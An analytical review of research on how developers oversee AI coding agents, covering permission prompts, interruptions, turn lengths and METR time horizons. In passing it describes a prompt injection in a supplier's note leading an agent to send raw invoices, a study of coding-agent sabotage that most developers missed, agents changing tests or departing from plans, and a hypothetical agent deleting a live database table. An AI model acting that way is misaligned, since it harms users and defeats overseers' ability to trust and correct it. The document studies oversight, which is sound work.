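Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, 14 of whom used AI assistants daily, and turned their recurring answers into the options for a survey. Just over half of the 115 survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The 8 who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission skipped the questions about prompts, which left 107. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

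| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check write, delete or privilege requests more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

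Most respondents say they approve routine requests quickly and slow down for risky or surprising ones. Since nearly all prompts are harmless, this is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on users noticing which requests are risky. Someone who has stopped looking at the prompts won't notice a delete request. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request over and over. Another still reads and approves each request but finds it exhausting.

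These answers seem inconsistent with the experiment. If the testers had resembled the survey respondents, and the careful readers among them had all refused the dangerous command, at least 48% would have refused, but only 13.6% did. Among the respondents, 56.1% also said they would never grant an agent administrator rights, and 23.4% said they would never let it delete files. Part of the difference must come from the setting, because the respondents were thinking of their own machines and the testers were using somebody else's. But there are also good reasons to doubt the self-reports.

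The survey's answers don't agree with each other. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but in a separate question 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some people may pay close attention without reading the requests carefully, or the answers may depend on how flattering the question is. A third admitted to having become less careful, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

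Other surveys report different results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of agent permissions, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and the other 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approve each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

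People have no incentive to admit to careless approval, so these figures are probably more reliable than claims of careful reading and, if anything, too low. They are still rough. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding the rest mainly because they were completed implausibly fast. The 64% would also include a developer who approves every web search without reading it but reads every shell command carefully.

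#### Careful people who approve carelessly

Wu and colleagues found little evidence that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the action, because a command that deletes a database or sends out a password may leave no trace in the code.

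Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The difference may instead arise because some respondents are more candid than others or more inclined to tick boxes. The result doesn't support the idea that warning developers about agents will make them read the prompts. For most types of action, respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than the rest did.

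People may not notice when they stop paying attention. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

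Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had run checks, but not ones that could expose the defect. The tasks tested judgement of finished code, so they aren't direct evidence about permission prompts. But they show how a person can truthfully report having been careful and still have missed the problem. Someone who looks at each command, sees nothing odd and clicks "yes" would probably report in Salerno's survey that they read requests carefully.

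### What a prompt lets the reader see

Some approvals go wrong even when the user reads the prompt. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A larger number, 80, involved users who had turned approval off.

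*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that commercial products show users the most information for file edits, where they see the changed lines, and for plans, where they see a description of the work. But most approval prompts are for single commands, and for those users typically see one line of raw text. This may be another reason why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, since they can read a plan and disagree with it. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect the changed lines were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings and access to sensitive data without close review.

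*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file named report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name is ordinary, and nothing else in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule, so a user could read the whole request and still wrongly approve it.

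Eighty volunteers were assigned to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in email, document and purchasing tasks.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
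| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 32.5%. Organising the same information better seems to have reduced them further, but so few people saw each version that this further drop could be due to chance. The volunteers also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the prompts included more information, so part of the improvement may come from general suspicion.

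With the barest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, even though the prompt didn't reveal some of the violations. The most likely reason is that they stayed alert because they had only 12 requests to judge and half were unsafe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which non-programmers who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach. Their session was also short, with a high share of bad requests, and each action was described in plain language. Coding agents instead show users dozens of terse prompts, hardly any of which should be refused.

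Better prompts would also take longer to answer. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 of the short prompts would take about 27 minutes of a developer's day, and 100 of the most effective ones about 55. Spending 55 minutes is hard to justify when nearly every command is harmless, but ten of the most effective prompts would take under six minutes. Such prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks rarely, so something other than the user has to handle the routine commands.

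## Watching, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

Users who stop reading permission prompts, or turn them off, may still oversee the agent in other ways. Anthropic believes that experienced Claude Code users stop approving each action beforehand and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the rise in auto-approval with experience reflects a change in how users oversee the agent, and requiring approval of every action might add friction without making anyone safer.

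### Interruptions and questions in Claude Code

Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The figures cover the same users as the auto-approval data. The rate may level off among the heaviest users, but there are too few of them to be sure.

Both interruption rates are low. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions. At that length, new users interrupt about once in five sessions and experienced users about once in three.

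The agent also stops of its own accord. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions also became more common as tasks got harder, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason:

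| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
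| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent contributes to oversight when it asks a question, because this returns a decision to the user. But the agent has to recognise that it is unsure, and one that has confidently misread a request has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

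### Whether more interruptions mean more watching

A user interrupts an agent only when they are watching and see a reason to stop it. The interruption rate is therefore the share of turns the user watches multiplied by the share of those turns in which they see a reason to stop the agent. Suppose a new user watches 50% of turns and sees a reason to stop the agent in 10% of those, which gives a rate of 5%. If an experienced user watches only 30% of turns but sees a reason to stop the agent in 30% of those, their rate is 9%, nearly double the new user's even though they watch less.

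Anthropic's figures can't rule this out. Experienced users might have more cause to interrupt because, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They might also interrupt more if they were getting worse results.

Longer turns would also raise the rate by giving users more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a prompt typically led to about five actions when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. If every action were equally likely to be interrupted, a 5% rate on five-action turns would become 11.6% on 12-action turns (1 − 0.95^(12/5)), which is more than the 9% Anthropic observed. Turns only about 1.8 times as long would account for the whole rise. But expertise at a task isn't the same as having run many sessions, so this doesn't prove that longer turns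 explain it.

Turning off prompts can also raise the interruption rate even if users pay no more attention. A user in Manual mode can refuse an unwanted command at the prompt, while a user in full auto-approve has to interrupt the agent. This fits Anthropic's view that oversight changes form, but the extra interruptions may only replace refusals.

Not all interruptions correct a mistake, either. In 36% of them, the user stops a hanging agent, has enough help already, wants to take over or has a change of mind. Somebody has to be present in all these cases, but noticing that an agent has been stuck for ten minutes takes much less attention than noticing that it is about to delete the wrong folder.

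Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff needed to intervene less, so it treats fewer interventions as a sign of better work in this group and more interruptions as a sign of active monitoring in another. Both conclusions could be correct, but the number of interventions can't establish either. It also doesn't capture users who follow every line and find nothing to correct.

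Planted mistakes test attention more directly. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of supervising several agents at once, cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Deliberate sabotage is probably harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so the 94% may overstate how much users miss in normal work. Still, the result suggests that developers can't be assumed to notice a serious problem just because they are present.

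### The sessions in SWE-chat

Outside researchers can now check some of Anthropic's findings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users of coding agents. The users had installed Entire, a tool that records sessions and links them to the resulting commits (saved sets of code changes), and published the records in public repositories. The September 2026 version of the dataset has more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April, so older citations give different numbers.

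To make their oversight figures comparable with Anthropic's, Baumann and colleagues used only Claude Code sessions, which make up 69% of the collection.

| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Claude Code customers | Open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns, rising to about 9% with experience | 4.5% of turns |
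| Agent asks for clarification | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns |
| User pushes back after a turn | Not reported | 45.7% of turns |

The 4.5% interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, although people who install a new tool for recording their agents are unlikely to be beginners. One explanation is that the dataset leaves out many failed sessions, because a user who abandons all of the agent's work commits nothing. Those sessions probably contain more interruptions than most. The sample is also uneven, with about 16% of sessions coming from Entire's own repository.

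Some of the recorded interruptions were probably users rejecting a plan rather than stopping an agent they were watching. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although such actions make up only 0.1% of all actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent then waits for the user to accept the plan. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If users interrupted 4.5% of the dataset's 229,000 prompts, there were about 10,300 interruptions, and 14.7% of those is about 1,500, or half of the 2,966 plans presented. If Claude Code accounts for only 69% of the prompts, as it does of the sessions, the share is about 35%. Anthropic's figure for rejected plans, 39%, is between these two estimates. Excluding the interruptions that followed a plan lowers the interruption rate from 4.5% to about 3.8% of turns.

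#### How often agents ask

The two sources differ more seriously on how often the agent asks questions. In Anthropic's data the agent stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, while in SWE-chat it asks less often. The most likely reason is that they define questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only uses of Claude Code's dedicated question tool, which presents the user with structured options. That would miss cases where the agent ends its turn by asking for a password or a test result in ordinary text. Anthropic's count can include those cases because it had Claude read the sessions and judge why the agent stopped.

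Differences in users and product versions may also contribute to the gap. The rate in SWE-chat stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026, so newer models don't seem to have changed it much, but Anthropic's data are mostly older. Since SWE-chat is public, a researcher could apply Anthropic's broader definition to it and see how much of the gap remains. Until then, the 3% is better evidence that agents rarely use a particular tool than that they rarely ask.

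#### Pushback after a turn

Pushback is far more common than interruption. Baumann and colleagues define it as a prompt that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something doesn't work. Together, interruptions and pushback occur in 50.2% of turns. Pushback is good evidence that users look at the results or at least try them out, but it comes after the agent has acted. The definition also includes prompts from users who have changed their minds about what they want.

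The percentage is uncertain because a small language model labelled the prompts. On a test set of 100, it agreed with human labels about whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. If all the errors went in one direction, the true rate could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower. Even the lower figure would be several times the interruption rate.

#### Sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything

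Baumann and colleagues also found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Part of the rise may come from new participants, since the collection grew from 205 to 707 repositories between the April and September versions.

Users still pushed back when the agent wrote all the code, at about the same rate as in other sessions. As these sessions became more common, the overall rates of interruption and pushback stayed steady. A person can specify a program in detail and correct it repeatedly without typing any of the code.

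However, this scrutiny may miss defects that users can't easily see, such as an insecure login page that looks normal. Commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the user wrote everything. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and a third of them came from a single rule about build settings, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of projects. It is still consistent with Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that people spot visible failures and overlook silent defects.

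### What developers report doing

Surveys can cover practices that leave no trace in usage records. Salerno and colleagues asked the 107 practitioners in their permission survey how they oversee agents, and allowed more than one answer:

| Practice | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
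| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The first and fourth answers add up to more than 100%, so at least 9.4% of respondents gave both. The same person can give both answers because people adjust their oversight to the task. About 70% pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% supervise less after the agent has performed reliably. Deadlines also affect oversight. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided "I'm not going to read anything", then tested the result and shipped it.

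The 69.2% could also include many people who rarely watch the agent, because someone who stopped it once last month could truthfully say they interrupt when necessary. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They mostly intervene to keep the work on course. Sixty-five percent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 51% because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% had stepped in to stop a risky or destructive command, although such commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings.

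Interviews suggest that live monitoring is less common than these survey answers imply. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning. Instead, they set limits, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues think live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. That reason would apply less as people hand over longer tasks.

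More recent interviews found that users watched more, but watching didn't always help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do while an agent runs. Ten often watched it for errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running record hard to follow, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing." Eleven also switched to other work while waiting, and seven reported using their phones or social media.

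Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with other safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with the use of various safeguards and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. The analysis didn't measure how closely people watched a running agent, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's account. But if oversight only changed form, one might expect developers who granted more autonomy to use more of these safeguards.

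### What an interruption can prevent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove an abandoned newsletter feature from a web application. The developer has turned off approval prompts, and the agent can reach the live database and the company's email service. It finishes in one turn of 20 actions, which is longer than average but not extraordinary. Anthropic found that a user's prompt leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

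| Actions | What the agent does | If the user interrupts just afterwards | If the user reviews at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–8 | Reads files | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |
| 9–14 | Edits six files | The user restores them before the agent builds on a mistake | The user restores them and discards later work |
| 15 | Deletes the subscriber table from the live database | Too late | Only a backup can restore the data |
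| 16 | Emails 400 subscribers that the newsletter has closed | Too late | Nobody can recall the emails |
| 17–20 | Updates the documentation and runs the tests | The user restores the documentation | The user restores the documentation |

If the agent misunderstands the request and the user notices at action 9, interrupting it prevents 11 further actions, including the two irreversible ones. Monitoring is most useful in cases like this, where a visible mistake comes well before the harmful action.

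Now suppose the edits look fine and the first sign of trouble is the command at action 15. The database may delete the table in a fraction of a second, while the user needs several seconds to read the command, understand it and press Escape. If the agent starts a new action every five seconds and the user takes eight seconds to react, the emails have gone out too. A permission prompt would have held the command for as long as the user needed. The user might still have approved it without reading, but an attentive user could have refused.

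Some actions take long enough that the user can stop them partway. Interrupting the deletion of a large folder may save the remaining files, but the user then has to find out which ones are gone, and the agent may not know. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Interrupted terminal tool result can't distinguish “cancelled at approval prompt” vs “cancelled mid-execution”*, describes the same message appearing whether the user had dismissed the permission prompt, so the command never ran, or had stopped a running command that might already have changed something. An agent that receives this message could wrongly assume that nothing happened, or repeat a command that had already partly run.

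#### When later review is enough

Later review can therefore replace approval only if someone can undo the action before it does harm. That seems possible for most actions. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in its API sample as irreversible (for example, emailing a customer). But a low rate per action doesn't make long turns safe. If irreversible actions were scattered at random, about 15% of 20-action turns would contain at least one (1 − 0.992^20). That figure is probably too high for coding, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and the sample includes customer service and other work outside programming.

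Even for reversible actions, later review works only if somebody finds the problem, and the amount of code agents write makes problems harder to find. In an interview study cited by *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), one developer said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 since coding agents arrived. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

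Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both can mislead, since an agent may depart from its plan or change the tests. Some developers review serious work more strictly, and one reads and approves every line, but they give agents far more freedom on prototypes.

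Even a careful code review could miss the deleted subscriber table in the newsletter example. The reviewer would need a record of the agent's commands to find it, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit agent actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted audit logs or other lasting records of what the agent had done.

Many developers want something between approving every step and waiting until the end. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In the newsletter example, the agent could ask before deleting the table and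 again before sending the emails, leaving the user to monitor and review the other 18 actions.

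## How long agents run alone and who makes the decisions

How long an agent works between check-ins limits how much it can do before anyone responds. Anthropic measured every turn in interactive Claude Code sessions and found a median of about 45 seconds, which stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January.

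Telemetry that jellyfishresearch collected from companies in spring 2026 has a similar distribution. The median turn lasted one minute, while 5% of turns lasted at least 8 minutes, 1% at least 27 and 0.1% at least 94. jellyfishresearch counted even the briefest turn as one minute, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's. Its longest turns were much longer than Anthropic's, which may be due to newer models, different users or the inclusion of idle time.

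### Ordinary turns and the longest ones

Most users rarely see one of the longest 1 in 1,000 turns. At about four turns per session, such a turn occurs about once every 250 sessions, or about every 50 days for someone who runs five sessions a day.

Long turns still take up a much larger share of the agents' time than of their turns. In 1,000 turns with jellyfishresearch's distribution, the longest 50 last at least 657 minutes in total (40 × 8 + 9 × 27 + 94), or about 11 hours. The shortest 500 last at most 500 minutes, a little over 8 hours. The median therefore describes the ordinary request, but it is a poorer guide than the longest turns to where agents spend their working time.

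New users can also shift both numbers. Suppose one in 1,000 turns by existing users lasts over 45 minutes, and none by newcomers do. Once newcomers account for half of all turns, only one in 2,000 lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic suggests this as one reason for the decline after mid-January, when its user base was growing rapidly. It also suggests that people returning from the holidays replaced hobby projects with narrower tasks at work.

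### Why turn length is a poor measure of autonomy

Turn length measures elapsed time, so it can change even when users grant agents the same autonomy. For example, a setting called Fast Mode made the model Opus 4.6 generate output 2.5 times faster, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes. An agent that divides an hour's work equally among three subagents (helper agents that run at the same time) finishes in 20 minutes.

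Some turns are long because the agent is waiting. Among the longest turns, jellyfishresearch found one agent that ran for over three hours while it waited for an automated build and test process to finish, and another that just checked something every ten minutes. The longest turns produced more commits than the shortest 90%, but not in proportion to their length. They averaged 0.404 commits compared with 0.020, or about 20 times as many, but lasted at least 23 times as long, since the shortest 90% averaged at most 4.1 minutes. These figures contradict jellyfishresearch's interpretation that the gain in productivity was more than proportional. An average of 0.404 also means that at least about 60% of the longest turns produced no commits.

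In 83% of the longest turns, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of the shortest turns. Part of this difference arises because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute stretch but only about 1% of a 94-minute one. A user who is reading the output presumably counts as inactive too. A long turn in Anthropic's data may also include approvals, because Anthropic doesn't list a permission prompt among the events that end a turn.

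### The claim that users grant less autonomy than models can handle

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If that's right, users could let agents run alone for much longer without any improvement in the models.

The length of the longest turns grew smoothly while Anthropic was releasing new models. If better models alone explained the growth, it should have come in jumps. Anthropic therefore suggests that heavy users were building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. But a jump could have been smoothed out because Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average and users may take weeks to adopt a new model.

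Later data also look less smooth. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, says the longest turns rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6. In jellyfishresearch's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. Even a smooth rise would be evidence of unused capacity only if the extra work was useful, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the longest turns succeeded.

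Anthropic also points to its own staff, who intervened less in late 2025 while succeeding more often on their hardest tasks. This is good evidence that they and their agents got more done with less intervention. But Anthropic released better models during those months, and its staff may have granted all the additional autonomy those models could handle, so the fall in interventions doesn't show how much more they could have granted.

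#### What METR's estimates measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic put the 99.9th percentile turn at about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh of that time. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the model's ability the longest turns use.

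METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and then runs the agent on each task six times. It fits a curve on which the probability of success *p* falls as the human time *t* rises:

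log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals 50%. The formula doesn't include the agent's running time, and METR says the horizon does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously.

METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in one hour, so a 42-minute turn would correspond to 3.5 hours of human work. At seven times the speed, it would correspond to 4.9 hours, and the gap would disappear. The median turn would still correspond to only about five minutes of human work, but that may be because most requests are small.

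It is easy to mistake a measure of how difficult a task is for a measure of how long an agent runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* does this when it says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. jellyfishresearch does the same when it extrapolates METR's trend to predict that agents will run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

#### The current horizon and its limits

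The horizon has grown quickly since Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Developers have released stronger models since then, so 16 hours is better treated as a minimum.

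METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

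The estimates also depend on how METR measures human time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the variation between the people tested would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and finds that a model can progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

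A more serious problem for the overhang claim is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The human testers also start with little context, like new employees, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. And users may reasonably want a success rate well above 50% before they leave an agent alone.

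Agents do much less well on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If those are hours of human work, an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks should have completed well over half. Results also varied greatly by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

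Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long when extrapolated from METR's measure as when based on real tasks inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based estimates are extrapolated from an index of benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap would still be large even if those estimates were several times too high. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

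Users therefore probably grant too little autonomy for some well-specified tasks that tests can check. On messier work, users who keep turns short may be judging the models correctly. Researchers could test this fairly by taking jobs that users normally split into several requests, giving the agent half of them as single requests and splitting the rest as usual, then comparing the results and the time people spend fixing them.

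### Unattended, scheduled and parallel runs

Anthropic's turn lengths cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude agents started by a schedule or a build system. In its June 2026 study of expertise, Anthropic describes the non-interactive use it left out as "a substantial share of activity" but gives no percentage. jellyfishresearch didn't separate runs by how they started. Usage data is therefore scarcest for runs with little or no human presence.

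In September, Anthropic published a measurement of its own staff's work, which Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" when a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while Claude does most of the work, according to a Chinese news report on the same data (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*). Claude led under 1% of the AI R&D work in February and about 26% in August. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

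About 30,000 agents were working at once at Anthropic in August, and the company analysed over a billion of their decisions from that month. That is more than 32 million a day, far too many for employees to approve individually. But the number of agents doesn't show how long each one worked without a person looking at it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI says its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Some Codex users outside the company also run several agents at once.

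Running agents in parallel reduces the attention a person can give each one. If four agents each work in 45-second turns, one finishes about every 11 seconds, which is too fast for one person to handle. With ten-minute turns, one finishes every two and a half minutes. People who run several agents therefore need longer turns, and during each turn they are likely to be dealing with another agent.

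#### Customer stories about long runs

The most striking accounts come from vendors. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers for the company's blog post *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three sets of proposed code changes. The engineer usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed. An employee at Gusto, a software company, had started 2,425 sessions since December, about ten a day. Agents there also compile daily notes unattended.

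These stories show that such runs happen, but not how common or successful they are. Anthropic chose the customers to promote automated review and had no reason to include an overnight run that produced nothing useful. Nuro's team also uses overnight runs for tasks with a clear numerical measure of progress, so the agent can check without human input whether its changes help.

The same customers keep control in other cases. The engineer at Nuro reviews each comment before the agent posts it on a colleague's code. Another Gusto employee typically works in 20-minute bursts and checks each action by hand when an agent can change production systems. This fits Katja Grace's expectation about high-stakes work.

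Vorwerck also reports a measurement showing that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. If permission prompts count as interruptions, removing them would produce such an increase even if the work stayed the same. For example, eight evenly spaced prompts divide a nine-minute task into one-minute stretches. Without the prompts, the agent works for nine minutes uninterrupted on the same task, taking the same actions.

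### How users and agents divide the decisions

How long an agent runs alone doesn't show how much it decides, because it can spend an hour carrying out detailed instructions or choose a project's whole direction in two minutes. To find out who makes the decisions, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

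On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is broadly right, although Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions.

Users' share of all decisions depends on how many planning and execution decisions a session has, so the two percentages (70% for planning and 20% for execution) can't show it alone. If a session has equal numbers of both, the user makes 45% of the decisions. If it has ten execution decisions for every planning decision, the user makes about 25% ((0.7 + 10 × 0.2) / 11). Decisions also differ in importance, and choosing a variable name shouldn't count as much as choosing a database.

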